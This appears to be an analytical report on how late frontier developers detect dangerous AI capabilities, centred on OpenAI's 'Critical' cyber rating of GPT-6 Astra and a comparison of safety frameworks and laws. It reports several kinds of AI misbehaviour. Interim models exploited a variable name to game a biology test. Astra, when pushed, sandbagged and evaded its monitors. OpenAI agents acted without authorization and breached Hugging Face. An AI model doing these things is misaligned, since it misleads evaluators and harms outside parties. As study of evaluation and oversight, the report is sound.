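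Ma told the model that a disproof already existed, asked for a few profound ideas and had it develop one of them. These hints do not contain the proof, but they reveal that the conjecture is false. A researcher who does not know this has to decide whether to try to prove or refute it, and Erdős had believed it was true. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier, which is compatible with Ma's result. The public model evidently had most of the mathematical ability, and the internal model could also find a disproof without being told that one existed.

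Users had been finding similar abilities in public models on their own. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes how Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of another Erdős problem and received a solution. Because Price gave no hints, this is clearer evidence of what a released model could do than repeating a result once the answer is known.

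The re-tests of Claude Mythos Preview are harder to judge, because companies that sell security products ran them. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models it tried, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters, detected the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used as a showcase. AISLE has its own system for finding flaws and benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. The models it tested also had an easier job than Mythos Preview. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, they received the relevant code and hints about what to look for. A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong points out that only one of them found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

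Choosing the piece of code in advance removes much of the difficulty of finding a flaw. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them seriously flawed, and a model always recognizes the flaw but also flags 2 percent of the sound functions. The model scores 100 percent if it is shown only the flawed function, but on the whole program it also raises about 200 false alarms, and someone has to check every alarm.

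Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* made the task somewhat more realistic by giving five models the complete file containing the OpenBSD flaw. No model gave a completely correct answer in its eight attempts. Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, naming the right function every time but presenting it as the main problem only once. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that the building blocks were already public but hard to use reliably. All three companies have a commercial interest in the subject, but Semgrep's result is a useful check on AISLE's because the public models did worse. Together, the three results make it likely that older models could recognize some of these flaws, but much less likely that they could have found them unaided in a large program.

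The Intrinsic Perspective argues that developers should test an older model as a control whenever they announce a discovery. For a fair comparison, the older model would need the same prompt, tools, computing budget and number of problems. The developer could then tell whether an earlier release had already crossed the threshold, which outsiders can only guess at. The drawback is that a developer might learn it had been selling a model with a dangerous ability for months, and would then have to disclose it.

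### What drug safety can teach

Medicines provide a much larger record of problems found after release. Drugmakers test a drug on a limited number of patients before approval, and the rule of three applies to these trials as well. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, it could still affect one in a thousand.

Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010. They counted three kinds of later safety event: withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and public safety notices. They found 123 such events affecting 71 of the drugs (32 percent), according to the abstract, which katheride reprints in *Hot Topics*, a medical library's blog. For those drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Only three events were withdrawals,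 so regulators mostly left the drug on sale and gave doctors new safety information.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, on provisional evidence. The median time to the first action was 2.2 years. The rate of 69 percent is higher than the earlier 32 percent, but the two are not directly comparable because this study also counted less serious label warnings. The FDA required the makers of 13 of the drugs to include safety analyses in their follow-up studies, and 12 of those 13 drugs had later safety actions, compared with 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active monitoring finds harms that would otherwise go unnoticed, though the FDA may have asked for more analysis of the drugs it already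 distrusted.

The drug record shows that testing before release misses many problems, even when the law requires it and specialists review it. The rate for drugs can't be applied to AI models, because a hidden ability, unlike a side effect, does nothing until someone uses it. Some users also try to get dangerous help from a model, while patients don't try to make a drug hurt them. The 4.2 years include the time regulators took to act on reports, so the first signs must often have come sooner.

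A new model can also reach millions of people in its first week, while a new drug may take years to reach a large number of patients. That should make discovery faster, which fits the lags of days and weeks for chess and ciphers. But developers replace their models within months, so a model may go out of use before anyone finds everything it could do. If its weights are public, people can keep searching indefinitely, and nobody can recall the weights.

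### An old ability or a later addition

An AI product often changes after release, unlike a drug, which is the same molecule when regulators add a warning as when they approved it. The developer may update the model without changing its name, connect it to a web browser or let it work for longer, and any of these can add an ability that the released version lacked. In that case, the product crossed the threshold when the developer made the change, and the original evaluation may have been correct.

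Developers can tell whether an ability was present at release or added later by keeping the released version and repeating the new method on it. Abilities found through step-by-step prompting were present at release, because only the user's text changed, while the model and its tools stayed the same. To find such abilities sooner, developers need to search more widely before release. Catching abilities added later requires testing again with every significant update, because cheap enhancements can improve a model as much as training it with several times the compute.

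When a model passes a test only with tools that outsiders built after its release, it can be unclear whether the model had the ability all along. Suppose a model fails a hacking test at its release in January, then passes in June using newly published agent software. If the software only organizes the work, a skilled user could have written it in January, and the model had the ability then. If most of the skill is in the software, as it was in the system that Riegler and colleagues built, the model may still lack the ability. Running a much weaker model in the same software helps to tell which is true. If the weaker model does equally well, the skill is probably in the software, and older models that passed their safety evaluations may now be dangerous when used with it.

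## How developers decide that a threshold has been crossed

After the tests have run, people at the developer still have to decide what the results mean. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI wrote an internal report on its safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leaders made the decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a public summary. Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests and risks. Test scores inform such decisions, but the tests are often too easy to show whether a model close to a threshold has crossed it.

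### Scores at the ceiling

A perfect score shows only a model's minimum ability. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. A model with a true success rate of 93 percent on such tasks would solve all 41 about one time in twenty, so the score leaves a little doubt about tasks of this difficulty. It gives no information about harder ones. Handicapping a model can sometimes show how far it exceeds a test, because a model that is only just good enough will start to fail. When OpenAI limited Astra's reasoning, the model still scored 100 percent at the lowest setting.

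A high score can also come partly from memory. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it. OpenAI suspected that such memories had inflated the result, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

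In OpenAI's policy, High is the level below Critical. The company has retired two tests it used to decide whether a model was High in cybersecurity, because models had saturated them. Tests of AI research have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce the results of published papers. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later.

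When a harder test replaces a saturated one, it has no agreed pass mark and no record of how older models did. OpenAI introduced three new biology tests with Astra and surveyed 14 outside experts to help decide what score should cause concern, a decision it called difficult. In a test that OpenAI retired at the same time, the model had to pick out which proteins in groups of five would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of the model worked out from a variable name in the test software that each group had exactly one.

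### Refusals, pass marks and staff surveys

Even when a test has a clear pass mark, a developer may have to decide how to interpret the score. OpenAI uses four tests for its High level in biology, which concerns whether a model could help novices create known threats, and bases the pass marks on how human experts scored. Because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, a low score may reflect refusals more than a lack of knowledge. The company therefore also calculates each score with refusals counted as correct answers.

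| What the test covers | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments that went wrong | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Whether Astra passes the multiple-choice test depends on how refusals are counted. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and its score rises to 54 if the 16 questions it did not fully answer count as correct. It therefore passes three of the four tests if refusals count as correct and two if they do not. OpenAI used the more cautious count, which was three, and treated the model as High. It also thought that two of the three passed tests might be saturated and that laboratory studies with human participants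 could still change the conclusion. OpenAI had begun treating models as High in biology in 2025, so more than a year later it was still acting on precaution.

Developers can also ask the people who use a model every day. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees in March 2026, and their median estimate was a fourfold increase in output. Anthropic itself doubted this number. Employees can only guess how much they would have produced without the model, and quadrupling output does not necessarily quadruple the speed of research. But a survey covers whole jobs, including the parts nobody has turned into a test.

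### What developers knew when they decided

Developers make some decisions before a model reaches the threshold itself. Google DeepMind sets a lower *early-warning threshold* so that it is alerted before a model reaches the real one. The table lists Google DeepMind's alerts for two models from 2025 alongside the main decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Date | Developer and model | Decision | What the developer knew |
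|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Applied stricter protections against weapons misuse | It could not rule out that the model needed them |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reported an early warning for cyberattacks | The model had reached the alert level but not the threshold |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treated it as High in biology and chemistry | It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm |
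| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reported an early warning for weapons of mass destruction | The model had enough technical knowledge for an alert, and the company was still evaluating it |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated it as High in cybersecurity | It had no definitive evidence that the model could automate whole attacks |
| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Tightened security and paused some work | It could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity |
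| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Declared it Critical in cybersecurity | It believed that the model met the definition |

The last row is the only case in which a developer stated that a model had the ability in question. In every other case, the developer acted on a suspicion or an early alarm. This is how a precautionary determination should work, but it leaves the developer with less reason to find out whether the model has the ability. The February decision on GPT-5.3-Codex was a false alarm if the model could not do what the High threshold describes, and it was late if an earlier model already could. The precaution was the same either way, so nobody can tell from the record which is true or calculate a detection lag.

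### Astra, from suspicion to declaration

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The second is that, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

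OpenAI ran the tests that raised its suspicion over a few days in early August. On the night of August 6 it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had told the US administration that it planned to delay the release. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and said it would ask government agencies and outside safety organizations to test the model.

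These precautions took considerable time and computing power. On August 18, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that many Astra workloads still had to be moved to more secure systems. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. It also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models.

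The threshold clearly led to the extra security rules for Astra, but it may have had less to do with the two-week pause in training than news reports suggest, and perhaps little. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing development when a model reached Critical, and calls this the first time the company had paused any development over safety. But when OpenAI described the pause in September, it said it had stopped the training after a security incident in July, to strengthen its systems.

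OpenAI's experts tested whether Astra met the definition by having it attack real, well-defended software in a laboratory. They gave it the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, and they supervised it for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some normal protections, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

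These runs add up to about 53 hours, less than a tenth of the 25 days between the August 7 announcement and the declaration. Experts also had to prepare the targets and check the results, and OpenAI was building safeguards at the same time. Experts had already done some assessment by August 7, so the company may have spent even less of the 25 days waiting for the model to finish.

The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and OpenAI acknowledges that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular tested the model without access to the public internet, which gave it less favorable conditions than OpenAI's own trials did. A committee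 that had only Irregular's results could reasonably have left Astra at High.

On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. Its plain-language explanation described a model that could exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems," but omitted the threshold's requirement that the flaws be of all severity levels. OpenAI's own trials covered one browser and one operating system, while Irregular's successful attacks also included phones and cloud databases. Counting these as "many" systems is a judgment, though a cautious one, because a stricter reading would have kept the model at a lower level.

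OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Its policy allowed the release of a Critical model if the safeguards were strong enough, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes live monitoring of the model's actions and better resistance to misuse. When tested with requests for forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other safeguards would have to stop the rest. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

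Stronger outside support came from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute believes this result supports the Critical rating for both models. The second part of the definition concerns whole attacks, which Zero Energy tests more directly than OpenAI's exploit trials do.

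Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes at an estimated cost of $50. That record is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent. No defenders were watching the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result is better evidence of the model's ability than of what a customer could do to a real company. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) notes that the institute had expected the test to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer." It had built Zero Energy after Claude Mythos Preview beat an easier network in April, and within eight months it needed a still harder test.

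### The missing date

OpenAI has dated its suspicion and its declaration, but nobody has dated the crossing.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the August 7 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| July 19 | OpenAI is testing a model from the same family as Astra | −19 |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical | 0 |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts its largest training run, for future versions of Astra | 21 |
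| September 1 | OpenAI declares Astra Critical | 25 |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | 27 |
| December 1 | The AI Security Institute publishes its results | 116 |

If METR's doubling time of 130.8 days applied, capability would have grown about 14 percent in the 25 days between suspicion and declaration, or 30 percent at twice that rate. OpenAI paused its largest training run for most of that time, so the overshoot from this part of the delay was probably small, and the unknown period before August 7 matters more.

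Staff were certainly running Astra by then, because OpenAI paused internal work on it. The company also stopped some of Astra's training after the July incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* gives the earliest exact date, July 19, when another internal model of the same family was in a test. If that model already had Astra's skill at hacking, the true lag was at least 44 days. But models in a family can differ greatly, so the date shows only that OpenAI was working with closely related models well before it suspected that the threshold had been crossed.

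OpenAI did not say in its announcements when it first used Astra internally, whereas Anthropic gave that date for Claude Mythos Preview. The date would show how long staff had worked with Astra before anyone assessed its danger, though not exactly when the model crossed the threshold. OpenAI could further narrow down the time of crossing by running saved checkpoints of Astra through the same trials that the finished model passed.

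### A share of the work that keeps growing

The automation of AI research may produce no single event that people can argue about, whereas a skill such as breaking into a hardened browser does. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported on September 17 that Anthropic estimated its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic relied on ratings from its own models to decide how much of it Claude had led, so errors in those ratings would carry over into the estimate.

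Suppose the share followed an S-shaped curve, rising from 1 percent in mid-February to 26 percent in mid-August. A company with a threshold of 10 percent would date the crossing to June. A company with a threshold of 25 percent would date it to August, and one with a threshold of 50 percent would expect it in early October. The choice of threshold therefore moves the date by almost four months, although nothing in the work changes abruptly at any of these levels. On the same curve, the share would already have been about 40 percent on the day the news reports gave it as 26 percent.

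Anthropic's written threshold concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and the share of work that Claude leads is a poor guide to that. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly while people did the rest at their old speed, research would go

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. By this reckoning, a doubling would require a share of 50 percent. The true effect could be larger, because Claude can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. It could also be smaller, because people have to check the results. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before does not settle the matter either, because its range was so wide.

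OpenAI tests for a comparable ability, which it calls AI self-improvement, and rated Astra below High. In one test, Astra solved 32 of 41 problems from the company's research that had taken experienced researchers hours or days. OpenAI considered this a meaningful improvement but short of its pass mark. A low rating is also reliable only if the model performed as well as it could. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without being caught. This makes a score below the threshold less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Astra held back in the research tests.

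Neither company's evidence supports a confident claim that its models have crossed a threshold for automated research. Each monthly figure looks much like the last, and a developer can always wait for one more. When an ability improves gradually, it is therefore especially important to decide in advance what to measure and what number counts as crossing the threshold, even if that number is somewhat arbitrary.

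### Whether OpenAI acted in time

There is a good case that OpenAI's policy worked as intended with Astra. The company announced its suspicion within a day of forming it, tightened security before it had proof, and released the model only after adding safeguards. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak as "proud that we are erring on the side of caution." The policy also had some effect on the company's behavior when delay was costly, so it did not exist only for show.

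The strongest evidence that OpenAI reacted late is the July incident in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI attributed the breach to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High, and a more capable model that it had not released. Axios reports that an internal team had noticed unauthorized behavior by the company's agents about a month before June 27. On that day a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff decided that the test could continue. The breach happened before OpenAI had declared any model Critical, which shows that a real event can reveal a dangerous ability before a formal rating does.

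OpenAI later wrote that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Hindsight probably makes the first observation look more alarming than it was, especially if the company's tests were turning up many other oddities. That excuse is weaker for June 27, because the monitoring tool had worked and people had a specific decision to make. The incident doesn't prove that either model met the full definition of Critical. But OpenAI described Astra as the first model it had *designated* at that level, which leaves open whether an earlier one had the ability.

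eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* concludes that the models' capability had outrun the company's ability to detect it. That is convincing for what happened inside OpenAI, where the company extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools only on August 7. It is less convincing for the public release, which came after the declaration and with the new safeguards in place. A policy can be early for customers and late for the developer's own computers, because staff train and test a model for weeks or months before anyone else can use it.

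OpenAI now requires a new Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it behaves as its developers intend, and then go through a period of restricted use before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes a broader revision of the Preparedness Framework. An alignment evaluation can stop a model that behaves badly, but it does not measure how dangerous the model would be if it misbehaved.

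## What current safety policies and laws assume about delay

Current safety policies contain some rules tied to a model's release and others that apply as soon as the model has the capability. Under the first kind, a developer that recognizes a crossing late may still be in time to protect the public, because it decides when to release the model. Under the second, it can't choose when the rule takes effect. The laws mostly let developers say when a threshold applies.

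### Rules for release and rules for development

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level must have safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. At the Critical level, safeguards must be working during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. The framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

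Suppose a model crosses a threshold at time $t_c$, the developer recognizes this after a lag $L$, and it then needs a time $S$ to put the safeguards in place. If the release date is $t_r$, the developer satisfies a release rule when

$$t_c + L + S \le t_r$$

If the ability appears during training, four months before the planned release, a developer with a two-month lag that needs one month for the safeguards will finish with a month to spare. It can also postpone the release. Under a development rule, the deadline is $t_c$ itself, and the condition becomes

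$$L + S \le 0$$

The same developer is now three months late. To be on time, it would have had to act before the crossing, based on a forecast or an early alarm. OpenAI's framework partly allows for this. It calls for extra safeguards on models that the company forecasts will reach Critical, and lets the company choose a checkpoint to test during training.

A developer can also avoid the problem by protecting every model at or above a capability level it has already reached. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This rule applies even if nobody has detected that a model crossed a new threshold. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

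Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarized the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 (2026) does not make that unconditional promise. The company argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

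### The rules side by side

The company policies in the table are version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026; OpenAI's framework of April 2025; and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind (2025) described a major revision of its framework. The company later added a note on version 3.1, dated April 17, 2026, which introduced a new set of capability levels for some kinds of risk.

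The legal texts are the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and follows California's law on most of these points.

| Rule | When tests must run | Later enhancements | Internal use | While a result is uncertain | Deadline for reporting incidents |
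|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No fixed interval; risk reports every 3 to 6 months | No separate trigger | Covered for misalignment and automated research | Anthropic argues its case in a risk report | None fixed |
| OpenAI | Before deployment | New tests after significant changes | Covers agents that substantially advance the frontier | Deeper tests; early work on safeguards if a crossing looks likely | None fixed |
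| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests, no fixed interval | Tests add agent software that later systems may use | Covers large-scale use in automated AI research | Safeguards begin before the threshold | None fixed |
| EU Code | Before sale, and at points the developer sets | New report after material changes | Assessment begins during development | Developer must allow a safety margin | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
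| SB 53 | Developer decides; report at each release | New report for a substantially modified model | Regular summaries of risk to the state | Developer's own policy applies | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours |

### What replaced the fixed schedules

Early policies set testing schedules that an outsider could check. Anthropic's first policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, and at least every three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so tripling both the compute and the efficiency of the algorithms is a ninefold increase. Google DeepMind's first framework aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

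In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It said the extra time had improved elicitation, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. This was a real concern, since some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting. But the longer interval adds a month and a half to the average wait between a crossing and the next test, so it reduces the detection lag only if the better tests catch enough crossings that hurried ones would have missed.

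Anthropic's current policy has no compute trigger. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. For a model that only its staff use, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A new ability to help with biological weapons does not by itself start the 30-day period.

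A risk report may describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If staff began using a model just after that date, no report might cover it for about seven months. The 30-day deadline is supposed to prevent this, but it starts only when Anthropic makes its determination, and the policy sets no deadline for that. These deadlines are for publishing an analysis, and Anthropic may test a model much earlier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes a section on its review of models before internal deployment.

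The old compute trigger had the advantage of coming sooner when progress was faster. At a ninefold increase in effective compute per year, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months. If the pace doubles, to an 81-fold increase per year in Anthropic's illustration, it takes 3.8 months. An interval of three to six months stays the same however fast models improve. Anthropic's new event-based triggers can respond to faster progress, but they depend on the company's judgment of what counts as "significantly more capable."

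### Later improvements and unclear results

OpenAI's framework treats the result of any single round of capability elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, and says the company will reassess its tests as techniques improve. A significant change in how OpenAI offers a model, such as allowing fine-tuning or adding major features, also brings the model back under the framework. But if users find a better prompt or write better agent software, new testing depends on someone at OpenAI noticing and deciding that it matters.

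The EU Code is more specific. It requires a developer to update its report on a model when further training, new tools or more computing time materially change what the model can do, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models. It also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. The Code does not specify the size of this margin, so two developers could comply with very different ones.

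Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and can find that a model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. In August 2026, OpenAI instead concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it tightened security on that basis. This precaution seems to have gone somewhat further than the framework required. When a model might be underperforming on purpose, the framework requires OpenAI either to find a way to overcome the sandbagging or to use a conservative upper estimate of the model's ability.

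Anthropic faced a similar difficulty under its previous policy. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. This approach lets a developer examine the danger without first settling whether a model has crossed the threshold, though a report is a much weaker safeguard than better security.

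### When the reporting clocks start

Under the EU Code, a developer has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. These periods begin when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement. California's 15-day reporting period also begins when the developer discovers the incident.

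Detection can take much longer than reporting. The earliest of Anthropic's 2026 testing incidents went unnoticed for about three months. If a deadline of 15 days from discovery had applied, a report could have arrived about 105 days after the incident and still been on time. New York's 72-hour deadline would have shortened that by only 12 days.

These rules also mostly concern harm, stolen weights and loss of control. A developer that discovers a dangerous new ability in a model has no incident to report if nothing has gone wrong yet. However, the EU AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model's training compute reaches 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or once the developer knows that it will.

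California's law relies heavily on companies' own safety frameworks. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). If a company defines a threshold in a way that takes months to meet, it can comply with its framework throughout that time.

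### A threshold with months of delay in its definition

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement in either of two ways. One is to be a "superhuman research-scientist agent," which OpenAI calls a leading indicator. The other, a lagging indicator, is to cause a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months." OpenAI gives the step from its model o1 to o3 as an example of a generation and four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took 20 weeks in 2024.

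The framework does not specify how many months "several" means. The table shows how much progress would occur before the model met the second condition.

| Meaning of "several months" | Generations, at four weeks each | Time the same progress would take at the 2024 pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.3 | 15 months |
| 4 months | 4.3 | 20 months |
| 6 months | 6.5 | 30 months |

These figures assume that progress instantly accelerates from its normal speed to five times that speed. If the speed instead rose exponentially over the preceding year, that year would bring $(5-1)/\ln 5$, or about 2.5 years of progress at the 2024 pace. The next six months, at five times the normal speed, would bring another 2.5 years. OpenAI would then have made about five years of progress in 18 months before it had to declare a crossing under this indicator.

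*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, estimates that the six months would contain roughly three years' worth of progress. That estimate is a little high for the six months alone and too low if the run-up is included. The critique also objects that OpenAI has not defined a generation or explained how to compare the progress between one pair of models with that between another. The first indicator is no easier to apply, because the framework does not specify what would show that an agent is a superhuman research scientist. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, outside organizations had tested it for biological and cybersecurity risks but not for self-improvement.

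Requiring a sustained effect makes sense because a single fast generation may be luck. Two research teams might finish their work at nearly the same time, or the company might release a model earlier than usual. Suppose one generation in ten appears to arrive five times too fast for such reasons. A rule triggered by a single fast generation would give a false alarm about once every ten generations, while three in a row would happen by chance only once in a thousand. Since the required response is to halt development, a false alarm could be very expensive and make staff less willing to believe the next one.

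The critique's evidence partly supports this defense. It cites an Epoch AI estimate of how fast training algorithms improve, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range, and concludes that a fivefold acceleration might be hard to tell from measurement error. But noisier measurements take longer to support a conclusion.

OpenAI says it wants tests with "high precision and high recall." Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of crossings that the tests catch. Waiting several months before raising an alarm improves precision and need not reduce recall, because the developer still catches the crossing eventually. Neither measure depends on how late the alarm is, so a rule could score perfectly on both and still allow 30 months' worth of progress to go by.

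The risk of false alarms is therefore a reason to wait before halting development, but only a weak reason to delay taking any action. OpenAI could restrict the use of its newest models in research after the first four-week generation, and halt development if the pace continued. Its framework includes an earlier level, High, at which a model helps researchers as much as if each had a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. But the only safeguard the framework specifies at that level is stronger security, which protects a model from theft without slowing the research.

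The critique compares OpenAI's fivefold speedup with Anthropic's threshold of a doubling, but the two have different baselines. OpenAI compares progress with 2024, while Anthropic compares it with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic's doubling must also exceed the fastest progress it has seen over at least three model generations without such help, which keeps the baseline from rising as AI does more of the research. The more important difference for delay is that Anthropic can count a doubling it expects, whereas OpenAI's lagging indicator requires a speedup that has already lasted for months.

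The critique instead proposes halting development when METR's time horizon reaches two months, with an independent body making the decision. A number fixed in advance would be an improvement, but nobody could apply this one yet. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, and in May METR's tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so someone would first have to build much longer tests.

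The wording of OpenAI's self-improvement threshold appears not to have changed. In April 2025, the company expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical in any category. OpenAI (2026) kept the framework as the foundation when it published a separate document on its legal obligations in May. It was rewriting the framework in August, but still linked to the April 2025 version when it declared Astra Critical in cybersecurity on September 1. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. That division could make the timing of safeguards clearer, but it does not redefine the self-improvement threshold.

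### How outsiders grade the policies

Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. A policy that combined the best practice of every company would have scored 54 percent.

On analyzing and evaluating risk, the median was 17 percent, and the combined policy would have reached only 39 percent. On governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them, the combined policy would have reached 75 percent. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but would improve how they analyze and evaluate risk much less.

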